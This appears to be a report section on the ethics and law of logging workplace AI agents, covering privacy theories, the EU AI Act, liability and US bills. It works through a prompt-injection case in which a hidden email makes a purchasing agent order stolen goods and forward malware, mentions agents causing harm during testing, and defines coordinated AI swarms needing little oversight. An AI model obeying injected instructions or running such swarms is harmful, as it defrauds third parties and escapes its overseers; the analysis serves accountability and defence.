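An employer has to record what an agent does to supervise it. An assistant handles a worker's email, calendar and requests, so the record that keeps the agent safe also records the worker. Security guidance mostly covers whether such a log is complete and whether anyone could alter it. Who may read it, and for what purpose, are ethical questions. The main principles are widely accepted, but the theories behind them can lead to different judgments of the same employer, and cultures have different traditions about who may watch whom.

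### One log, two uses

Suppose Priya, the warehouse manager, has an AI agent that reads her mail and orders stock. Her employer logs everything the agent reads and does, in case it has to investigate an incident. The log shows when Priya starts work and how long she takes to reply to people. It also contains a message from her doctor and a colleague's complaint about pay. A manager who opened the log could learn a great deal about her, even though nobody set out to monitor her.

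Five principles bear on what the employer should do. Versions of all five appear in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), which all 193 member states adopted, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*.

Accountability means that a person or organisation answers for what the agent does. The employer can't excuse a leak by saying that the agent decided to send the file. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever sets up an agent owes others an explanation even when not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. The employer should also be accountable for the log and record who opens it and why.

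Proportionality means collecting and keeping no more than the purpose requires. The employer might log every payment in full but lock the text of personal messages, so that investigators can read it only after an incident. It should also delete old entries, though deleting them quickly could remove messages that investigators need, because some attacks take weeks to do their damage.

Transparency to those affected means telling Priya, before she starts using the agent, what the log contains and who can read it. Her colleagues and suppliers should know too, since the log contains their messages.

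Consent is the weakest of the five principles in the workplace. If Priya needs the agent to keep up with her job, she can hardly refuse the monitoring, and the colleague who complained about pay never agreed to it. An employer can make consent more meaningful by letting staff exclude a private mailbox or work without the agent, but it shouldn't treat a signature as permission for monitoring that would otherwise be excessive.

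The right to contest a decision matters because logs can be misleading. If Priya's employer blames her for an order that a supplier's email prompted, she needs to see the log entries and give her side to somebody who can correct the decision. UNESCO recommends this kind of review for decisions that affect people's rights and freedoms.

### Is anyone in control of the agent?

The theory of meaningful human control grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. Militaries promised to keep a human "in the loop", but a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on has very little control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for real control.

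The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would act differently if the reasons or facts were different. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on its pictures, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

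The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody is in control. Priya's company could easily end up like this. The security team knows that an email can fool the agent but considers the orders Priya's responsibility, while Priya accepts that responsibility but has never heard of prompt injection.

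This theory gives the employer a good reason to keep the log. Baum and colleagues apply it to an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a research leader. She can't approve each one without losing the benefit of the agent. They propose that she set rules, values and conditions for escalation beforehand, then inspect the logs and revise the rules. Inspection matters because an agent can handle each message sensibly and still break her broader commitments, such as keeping unpublished work confidential.

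But the theory does little to protect Priya. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals. An employer that told the agent to report anyone who mentioned a union could meet both conditions if it understood the agent and accepted responsibility. One could object that Priya's reasons are also relevant and that the agent fails to track them. But deciding whose reasons count requires a further moral argument, which the theory does not provide.

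### Where does the information go?

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy. Every setting has norms about who may tell what to whom. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) lists the five parameters that define these norms: the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and the "transmission principle", or the terms on which the information is shared.

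When Priya's doctor emails her a test result, Priya is both the subject and the recipient, the doctor is the sender, and the information is shared under medical confidentiality. If the email is logged, anyone who reads the log becomes another recipient. A security engineer who sees the message while looking for an attack, and who has to keep it confidential, arguably respects the norm. If Priya's manager uses the same message to decide whether to promote her, the information has moved into a setting with different norms. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls this "contextual migration" and notes that it can occur even when the original access was legitimate.

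Contextual integrity is therefore good at distinguishing between two uses of the same log. Its main weakness is its reliance on existing norms. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) argues that it can't show what is wrong with practices that have become established. If every warehouse reads its workers' messages for long enough, the practice may start to look normal. Employers can also help create the norms, since *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) notes that company privacy policies may shape the terms on which information moves. Defenders can reply that applying the theory also involves checking whether a flow of information serves the purposes and values of its setting, a step that *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) describes. This helps, but employers and workers may disagree about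 what a workplace is for.

The theory of contextual integrity is harder to apply to agents because one instruction to an assistant may involve a doctor, a supplier and a personnel department. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports an ongoing dispute over whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory.

### Who has power over whom?

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*). The standard example is a slave whose kindly master rarely interferes. The slave still isn't free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

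Suppose Priya's employer promises that only the security team will open the log, and only after an incident, and it keeps that promise. Priya still has reason to be careful about what she writes if management can change the rule whenever it likes.

Critics say that non-domination is just an obscure name for being safe from interference, and that a reliably decent employer provides that safety. Pettit answers that making a master kinder is different from making him less of a master. The log lends some support to this answer because it can outlast the managers who made the promise.

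Republican political theorists disagree about what makes power arbitrary. On a procedural view, effective rules that everyone knows are enough to prevent domination. On a democratic view, the people subject to the power must share control of it. Pettit's example is Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob has power over Andrea, but he answers to her for how he uses it. An employer could do something similar by encrypting the log so that opening it requires two keys, one held by a workers' representative.

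The three theories give different verdicts when the details of the case change:

| What the employer does | Meaningful human control | Contextual integrity | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps no log | Doubtful, as nobody can check how the agent behaves | No objection | No objection |
| Lets only security staff read the log after incidents, but can change this rule at will | Satisfied, if someone understands the agent and accepts responsibility | Acceptable | Objectionable |
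| Secretly uses the log to appraise staff | Can be satisfied | Violation | Objectionable |
| Openly uses it for appraisals, in an industry where everyone expects this | Can be satisfied | Probably acceptable | Objectionable, if the employer alone sets the rules |
| Uses it for appraisals under rules that workers helped to write and can enforce | Can be satisfied | Depends on the purposes of the workplace | Acceptable |

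The second row matters most because a conscientious company is likely to be in that position. Non-domination requires more of such a company than the other theories do, and this seems right. If sharing control of the log is impractical, the company can still reduce its own power by deleting old entries so that later managers can't misuse them.

### Who may watch whom, and for whose benefit?

UNESCO's Recommendation starts from the rights and dignity of each person. Any limit on those rights must have a lawful basis and be necessary and proportionate, and nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. Governments apply the Recommendation voluntarily. It also notes that poorer countries have had too small a part in the debate over AI ethics.

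Some African philosophers base ethics on relationships. Ubuntu, an ethical tradition associated mainly with southern Africa, holds that a person is a person through other people. Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, distinguishes two versions. In one, people become fully human by taking part in a community. In the other, which the philosopher Thaddeus Metz developed and Segun prefers, communal relationships are good in themselves, and acting rightly means honouring people's capacity for them. An employer that quietly collects material against its staff would fall short of both ideals.

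Ubuntu also changes who has a say. *I Am Datafied Because We Are Datafied* (Reviglio and Alunge, 2020) uses it to support group privacy, the idea that a group can have a privacy interest of its own. This idea applies to the log because Priya's mailbox is full of other people's messages, and her permission doesn't cover them. Ugar's *Towards a Human-Centred Approach to Data Extraction* draws principles of care, dignity and beneficence from African relational ethics to guide companies that collect data. A log that protects staff from fraud and false blame would meet these principles more easily than one that only helps the company cut jobs.

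Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, doubts that Ubuntu can provide this much guidance. The concept means different things to different people, and it is unclear how it should change what a developer builds. Of five national AI strategies that Yilma examined, only Benin's reflected anything like Ubuntu, and only indirectly. Yilma also rejects treating Ubuntu as the ethics of the whole continent.

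Confucian ethics gives more weight to roles. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) summarises it as respect for the family and the pursuit of social harmony through virtues such as altruism and loyalty. People draw on it both to justify monitoring and to limit it. *Privacy Perspectives and Practices of Chinese Smart Home Product Teams* (2025) links some teams' acceptance of monitoring children to family duty and respect for hierarchy. Some team members thought ordinary people's privacy mattered less than that of the wealthy. Others put individual privacy first in particular cases, out of empathy and compassion. In the warehouse, a Confucian might allow a senior to watch a junior more readily than UNESCO would, but would expect the senior to do so for the junior's good.

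Indigenous data governance gives authority to the community that the data describe. Its best-known statement is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. If a clinic serving an Indigenous community used an agent to handle patients' records, the community's institutions would have a say in who could read the agent's log and whether the AI provider could train models on it. This is a stronger safeguard than asking each patient to sign a form, though it may not help a patient who wants privacy from the community.

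Surveys find average differences between countries. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) asked more than 6,000 internet users in four countries about facial recognition. Acceptance was highest in China and lowest in Germany, with the United Kingdom and the United States in between. The survey left out people who are offline, and respondents may have been wary of criticising a technology their government uses. Attitudes to facial recognition are also only weak evidence of how people feel about an employer reading an agent's log.

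An average is a poor guide to what a particular worker will accept, as the disagreements among the Chinese product teams suggest. A country's laws don't simply follow its supposed culture either. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) describes Europeans as more sceptical of surveillance technology, but also notes that China has strict data privacy laws. People outside the West worry about surveillance too. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom responds to a video about emotion monitoring in China by arguing that trust is impossible without privacy. A multinational company that wants to know what its staff in Shanghai or Cape Town think of the log would do better to ask them than to rely on a theory about their culture.

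### Can staff report a fault or stop the agent?

An organisation's own culture may matter more than the national one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, and an employee who expects to be punished for speaking up has little motivation to prevent it.

Aviation has long experience with this problem. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days, though crimes and accidents are excluded. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that made reporting confidential and protected those who reported. Reports from its air traffic controllers rose from fewer than twenty a year to several hundred. Flying had presumably not become that much more dangerous,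 so controllers must have been leaving many incidents unreported before the law.

In the 1990s, the management researcher Amy Edmondson compared hospital nursing teams and found that better-led teams reported more medication errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to admit mistakes. A company whose staff never report faults in an agent should therefore worry that the agent may have faults that staff are reluctant to report.

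Keeping the log out of appraisals is in the employer's own interest, because using it against staff makes it less useful for safety. Suppose Priya tells the agent to skip a check because she is in a hurry, and it pays the wrong supplier. If she can report this safely, the company may recover the money that afternoon. If the log feeds into her appraisal, she may say nothing, or she may do sensitive work outside the agent, where the log won't capture it. The protection should cover honest mistakes but not fraud, as similar protection does in aviation.

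Employees who stop an agent also need protection. Most alerts are false, so an employee who halts the agent at every alert will usually be wrong, even though the company should want them to do this. If a manager complains about the lost time after each false alarm, employees will soon let the agent run despite alerts. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts helps because following a rule takes less courage than making an exception.

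### Are the principles too vague to matter?

Principles for supervision should be specific, because any employer can call its monitoring proportionate. *Let Me Take Over* argues that guidelines on responsible AI often don't explain how to interpret their values, which makes it hard to assess whether a system follows them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that the concept of meaningful human control also remains relatively vague and contested in law. A vague principle can even do harm if a company adopts it only for appearance, for example by naming an employee as the accountable human without giving them any means of steering the agent. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* warns that people could remain legally liable for systems they can't effectively direct.

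The usual argument for ethical principles is that they work by guiding more specific rules. *From Principles to Practice* (2024) explains how the EU's AI Act turned the principle of traceability into a requirement that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically. A public body buying an AI assistant can also specify who may open the assistant's log, when the supplier must delete entries and how staff can challenge them, and reject any bid that doesn't comply.

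Designers can also build principles into software. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes an agent that labels each planned disclosure with Nissenbaum's parameters and checks it against the norms of the setting before acting. *Capable but Careless* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether agents working across several applications share what a task needs and withhold the rest. Both papers deal with what the agent discloses, but Priya's employer can also read the log without asking the agent. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) builds similar checks into a system that retrieves documents, and a company could use the same approach to control who retrieves log entries.

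Ethical principles can guide supervision where somebody has turned them into specific rules. "Respect workers' privacy" forbids almost nothing, but an auditor can check whether a company deletes its logs after 90 days. The principles don't determine whether 90 days is right, or whether 30 would leave investigators with enough logs. People have to decide that case by case, and the result will depend heavily on whether workers take part.

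## What does the law require, and who is liable when an agent does harm?

Much of the law that applies to AI agents predates them. The European Union has a general statute on AI, but its main duties for high-risk uses don't start until December 2027, and the United States has no comparable federal law. For now, anyone harmed by an agent has to rely mostly on contract and negligence claims. These claims work fairly well against the organisation that deployed the agent but badly against the company that supplied the model.

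### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, places heavy duties on high-risk uses, and places few or no duties on most others. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, including education, justice and employment. An agent that pays invoices is probably not high-risk, but one that evaluates warehouse staff is, because the employment category covers monitoring workers' performance and behaviour.

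Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The provider also has to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Deployers must monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider if it becomes dangerous. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. An employer therefore normally could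 not delete a high-risk agent's logs after 90 days.

Some duties under the EU AI Act apply whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A pushy AI sales agent would rarely meet all these conditions. The same article bans software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. So a supplier's clerk who negotiates by email with a procurement agent should know it is an AI agent.

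The Act also regulates the models that agents are built on. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice describes these duties in more detail, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the code requires every such provider to assess at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

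The duties for high-risk systems in the eight areas, including those in Articles 14 and 26, were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Where the Act fits agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act relies on assumptions that don't hold for agents: that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a distinct role.

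General-purpose agents are hard to classify because classification depends on what the provider intends a system for, and people use these agents for almost anything. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer wouldn't help if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

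For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy makes sense for software that reads X-rays, since a scan either shows a fracture or doesn't. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and often no single answer is correct. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to an agent that does most of a job well and fails absurdly at the rest. When Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, it found suppliers and managed stock competently but sold metal cubes below cost. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation 5.

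Robustness is a better fit because it concerns how a system behaves when conditions change, but the Act treats it mainly as resistance to technical faults, with remedies such as backup systems. An agent that pursues its goal by unacceptable means may have no such fault. Article 9 also requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, but only risks they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

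The most important criticism for security is about the Act's rules for deployers. They often have the most control over an agent, but the Act mainly requires them to monitor it and keep logs to ensure it performs properly. The rules for model providers are stricter, but providers can't foresee every combination of tools and accounts. Providers must give businesses that build on their models a "good understanding" of what those models can and can't do. Gardhouse and colleagues think this duty is too vague, because a provider could meet it with general caveats and a business would have little power to demand details.

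The Act is strictest for agents that are high-risk and run on a model with systemic risk, and most of this analysis concerns them. Far fewer rules apply to an ordinary procurement agent, although a hijacker could use it to steal a great deal of money. A defender of the Act could fairly reply that regulators can interpret words like "robustness" broadly, and that the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights rather than company funds. But broad interpretation requires regulators with time and expertise, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that there are enough of them. They also warn that splitting enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office could delay action.

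### Monitoring workers and citizens

Older laws restrict what an employer can do with an agent's log. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for processing personal data. Consent rarely provides one at work, so employers usually claim a legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud, which they must weigh against the workers' interests. They must also tell workers what they collect, collect no more than they need, and assess the impact beforehand if the monitoring is likely to be high-risk. An employer that keeps a log to investigate attacks can't simply start using it for appraisals, because the GDPR restricts the use of data for purposes incompatible with the original one. This restriction gives legal force to something close to Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity.

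The leading European case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. A company dismissed an engineer after reading messages, including some to his fiancée and his brother, on an account he had set up for work. Company rules banned personal use, but in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, because its courts hadn't properly examined whether he knew how closely the company would monitor him or whether the company could have used a less intrusive method. Germany goes further and gives elected works councils a say over technology that can monitor staff, an arrangement similar to the log that opens only with two keys, one held by the workers.

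American employers face fewer legal limits on monitoring their staff. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages, but its exceptions for consent and for those who run the communication system allow most monitoring of company accounts. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, but doesn't require them to limit it. Labour law does forbid private employers to spy on union organising, and an employer that told its email assistants to report staff who talk to a union would probably break this rule. But labour law doesn't protect supervisors, so a warehouse manager like Priya might have no claim. The colleague who complained to her about pay probably would have one, but would first have to find out about the instruction.

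Governments face different limits. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, surveillance must have a legal basis and be necessary in a democratic society. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights allowed states to intercept communications in bulk, but only with independent authorisation at the start and independent review afterwards. The US Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's phone location records, partly because such records reveal a person's life in unusual detail. An assistant's memory may reveal more. The AI Act adds little protection against intelligence services because it exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

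### The hijacked order

Suppose an attacker sends Priya an email with hidden instructions. Her company's purchasing agent reads it and orders $60,000 of made-to-measure shelving from Castell, a small manufacturer, for delivery to a rented yard. Castell builds and delivers the shelving, and thieves collect it. The agent also forwards Castell an infected attachment, which destroys design files that cost $15,000 to replace. Priya's company refuses to pay for an order that nobody there wanted. The attacker owes Castell for both losses but has vanished.

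Castell has little to gain from suing Priya, the user. She made no contract of her own, because she was buying for her employer. To show negligence, Castell would have to prove that she was careless, and she only asked an agent to deal with her mail. If she had switched off a safeguard, the negligence case would be stronger, but her employer would normally be liable for that too.

Castell's best claim is against the employer, for the price of the shelving. The employer can't avoid paying just because no human saw the order, since the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets software form a contract without human review. The main dispute would be whether this order counts as the employer's own act.

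Courts could borrow from the law of agency, which deals with people who act for others. An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense, because it isn't a legal person, and American law has generally treated programs as tools of whoever uses them. But under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company that leads others to believe someone may act for it can be bound by what that person does, even if it didn't authorise it. Priya's company gave its agent an ordering account and paid for earlier orders, so Castell could reasonably trust the next one. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about a refund. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

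This claim could still fail on the facts. If the agent had never before ordered more than $5,000 of goods, or had always sent them to the warehouse, perhaps Castell should have called the company to check. Castell's contract with the company might also require a signature for large orders.

A negligence claim suits the destroyed files better. Castell would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, was careless, and caused the damage through that carelessness. Carelessness may be fairly easy to show, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners have published guidance on limiting an agent's access. If the company ignored this guidance, it can hardly call the attack unforeseeable. Proving causation depends on the log, which the company holds. An American court can order the company to hand it over, but many European courts have narrower powers to do this. If the company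 kept no log, Castell may never learn what the agent read.

The provider is the hardest target, and Castell has no contract with it. Suppose that Castell accuses the provider of carelessly leaving out a filter against prompt injection. Attacks like this one succeed with probability *p* without the filter and *q* with it. If the filter never helps an attacker, the chance that it would have stopped this particular attack, given that the attack succeeded, is

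1 − *q*/*p*

A civil court usually asks whether carelessness more likely than not caused the harm, so Castell needs *q* to be less than half of *p*. In Gray Swan's stronger coding test, probes cut attackers' success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. With numbers like these, the chance that the missing safeguard caused the harm would be about 77%, and Castell would meet the test. If a filter cuts the rate from 10% to 6%, the chance is only 40% and Castell would lose, even though leaving out the filter had raised the risk by two thirds. Courts are also wary of deciding a case on statistics alone, and the provider would argue that a coding test is weak evidence about orders for shelving.

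Lawyers disagree about how much an agent's unpredictability adds to this problem. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) challenges the common assumption that unpredictability rules out causation. The challenge seems right for the hijacked order. Nobody could have predicted the exact email, but prompt injection is a well-known danger, and the law often requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable.

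Product liability is meant to spare victims from proving carelessness, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It helps victims by letting courts order disclosure of evidence and sometimes presume a defect. But only people can claim under it, not companies, and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so Castell can't recover anything under it.

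In the United States, courts disagree about whether software is a product, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims over the design of a chatbot app proceed. Castell would also have to prove a defect, usually by showing that a safer design was practical. A model that occasionally obeys an attacker isn't obviously defective when every model tested in Gray Swan's competitions did the same. Courts often refuse to award purely financial losses in product liability cases, so Castell probably couldn't recover the price of the shelving, but perhaps could recover damages for the files.

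In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with agents, including some that caused harm during testing, before any product was on sale.

### Should providers pay without proof of fault?

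With AI legislation moving slowly in Washington, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes lawsuits under existing law as one of the main ways to get redress in the near term. Some lawyers want to make these suits easier to win through strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues for extending it to advanced AI because some risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever precautions a developer takes.

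The Hugging Face break-in illustrates this argument, because OpenAI chose to run the tests and Hugging Face had no part in them. Criminal law is a poor alternative in such cases. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws may require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. Ohm recommended strict liability for developers, although he also thought existing state tort law was flexible enough to cover many harms by agents.

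The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a strict liability bill that would let victims sue for up to six years after discovering an injury. It would also void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability. Otherwise, a large provider could use its terms to make smaller customers pay the damages it owes.

In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers. The concern about open models is serious, because their developers would have to pay for harm from uses they can't monitor or stop. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) discusses the opposite policy, giving companies immunity from liability if they accept outside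 audits and disclose more. That might reveal problems sooner, but a victim like Castell would bear the loss.

Strict liability for providers is most convincing when the provider runs the agent. In Castell's case, the employer decided that the agent could place a $60,000 order without approval. If the provider alone had to pay, employers would have less reason to set a spending cap. The Future of Life Institute's second model bill (2026), on product liability, handles this better. It would let a victim recover damages from developers, distributors and deployers together, and then divide the cost according to what each contributed to the harm.

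### California, Singapore and China

Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the excuse Air Canada tried. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that the victim was partly to blame. In California, Priya's employer could therefore still blame the attacker, though not the agent, and Castell would still have to prove the rest of its case.

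Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy before deployment, make particular people accountable, apply technical controls, and give users the information they need to use agents responsibly. The framework suits agents better than the AI Act does because it focuses on permissions and the deployer. But it is voluntary, so Castell couldn't sue someone merely for ignoring it, though a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

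China has regulated AI through a series of narrower rules. Its 2023 measures on generative AI make companies that offer such services to the public responsible for the content the services produce, and since September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated material. The 2023 measures don't apply to companies that only use AI internally, so they would probably not cover a private purchasing agent. The Personal Information Protection Law applies to monitoring at work. It lets employers process data without consent when this is necessary for personnel management under lawful workplace rules, and it gives people a right to refuse important decisions made solely by software. For the stolen shelving, a Chinese supplier would rely mostly on ordinary contract and fault-based liability, as Castell does.

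### The US federal proposals

Congress had passed none of the major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026. At the end of September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", Roll Call reported, but victims cannot enforce them in court.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's rule would stay in force.

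| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would test models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards and liability to third parties |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced in the Senate | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
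| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Revised version, without the Republican who co-led the original | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act would put the government's present control over model releases on a statutory basis. The SAFE AI Act matters most for victims because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Rep. Sara Jacobs also promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

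The liability rule would clearly help a company in Hugging Face's position. Whether it would help Castell depends on what counts as unintended. The provider never meant its model to order the shelving, but an attacker did, and NIST's incident guidance treats an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. If the final law did the same, it would not cover harm by hijacked agents. Congress could avoid this by making the test depend only on what the provider and deployer intended.

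Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, though the emergency powers would take effect almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the Act's biggest problem. A more immediate problem is that any of the three bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to start again.

Some narrower bills deal only with liability. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm by agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). When Hawley announced it,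 he said developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, a division that would suit Castell's case well. Under the AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, a deployer may be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and would then have to try to recover the money, as *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* (Leake & Andersson) explains. That would help victims of an agent built on a foreign model.

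### Agents that obey the law

All these rules apply to companies and people. Another proposal is to build agents that refuse to break the law. This is appealing because wrongdoers now need human accomplices, who sometimes refuse, but may one day need only software. If the employer that wanted reports on union organisers had such an agent, the agent would decline to write them, and no worker would have to discover the instruction and go to court.

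The proposal has a legal difficulty, because courts decide whether a person or company broke the law. An AI agent is neither, so strictly speaking nothing it does is illegal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the Law-Grounding Problem. Its solution is to make agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties but no rights. A court could then find that an agent had violated a statute. A simpler alternative would be to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. Neither approach would compensate the people an agent harmed, because the agent has no money to pay them.

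The main objection is that someone has to interpret the law for the agent. Labour law, for instance, protects Priya's colleague but may not protect Priya if her job makes her a supervisor. Lawyers could argue about that for months, but an agent has to decide in seconds. If the provider settles such questions in training, one company's reading of the law will govern millions of users, who can't appeal. If the government settles them, officials can enforce their own interpretation before any court has reviewed it. In a country with repressive laws, an agent that always obeyed the law might have to report dissidents. An attacker could also exploit the agent's obedience by sending it a forged court order.

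Supporters can reply that companies already act on their own lawyers' reading of the law, and that courts correct them later. An agent could refuse only what is clearly illegal and pass doubtful cases to a person. This would still stop the worst instructions and leave most interpretation to people a court can question. But it would do little about conduct whose legality is in dispute, which includes much workplace monitoring in the United States. Providers that train agents this way should at least publish the interpretations they use, so that workers, customers and courts can challenge them.

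## How cheaply can organisations use agents to influence opinion?

Organisations have long paid people to post opinions under false names. AI agents can write the same posts for a small fraction of the cost, and one operator can use them to run many accounts, so the cost of writing now hardly limits a campaign. Getting people to read the posts is much harder, and several of the operations that investigators exposed in 2025 and 2026 failed at it. Those that reached a larger audience mostly did so through news outlets and influencers rather than through large numbers of fake accounts.

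### What an AI swarm is

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five features:

1. The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
2. They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to the responses of people and platforms.
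4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can work across several platforms.

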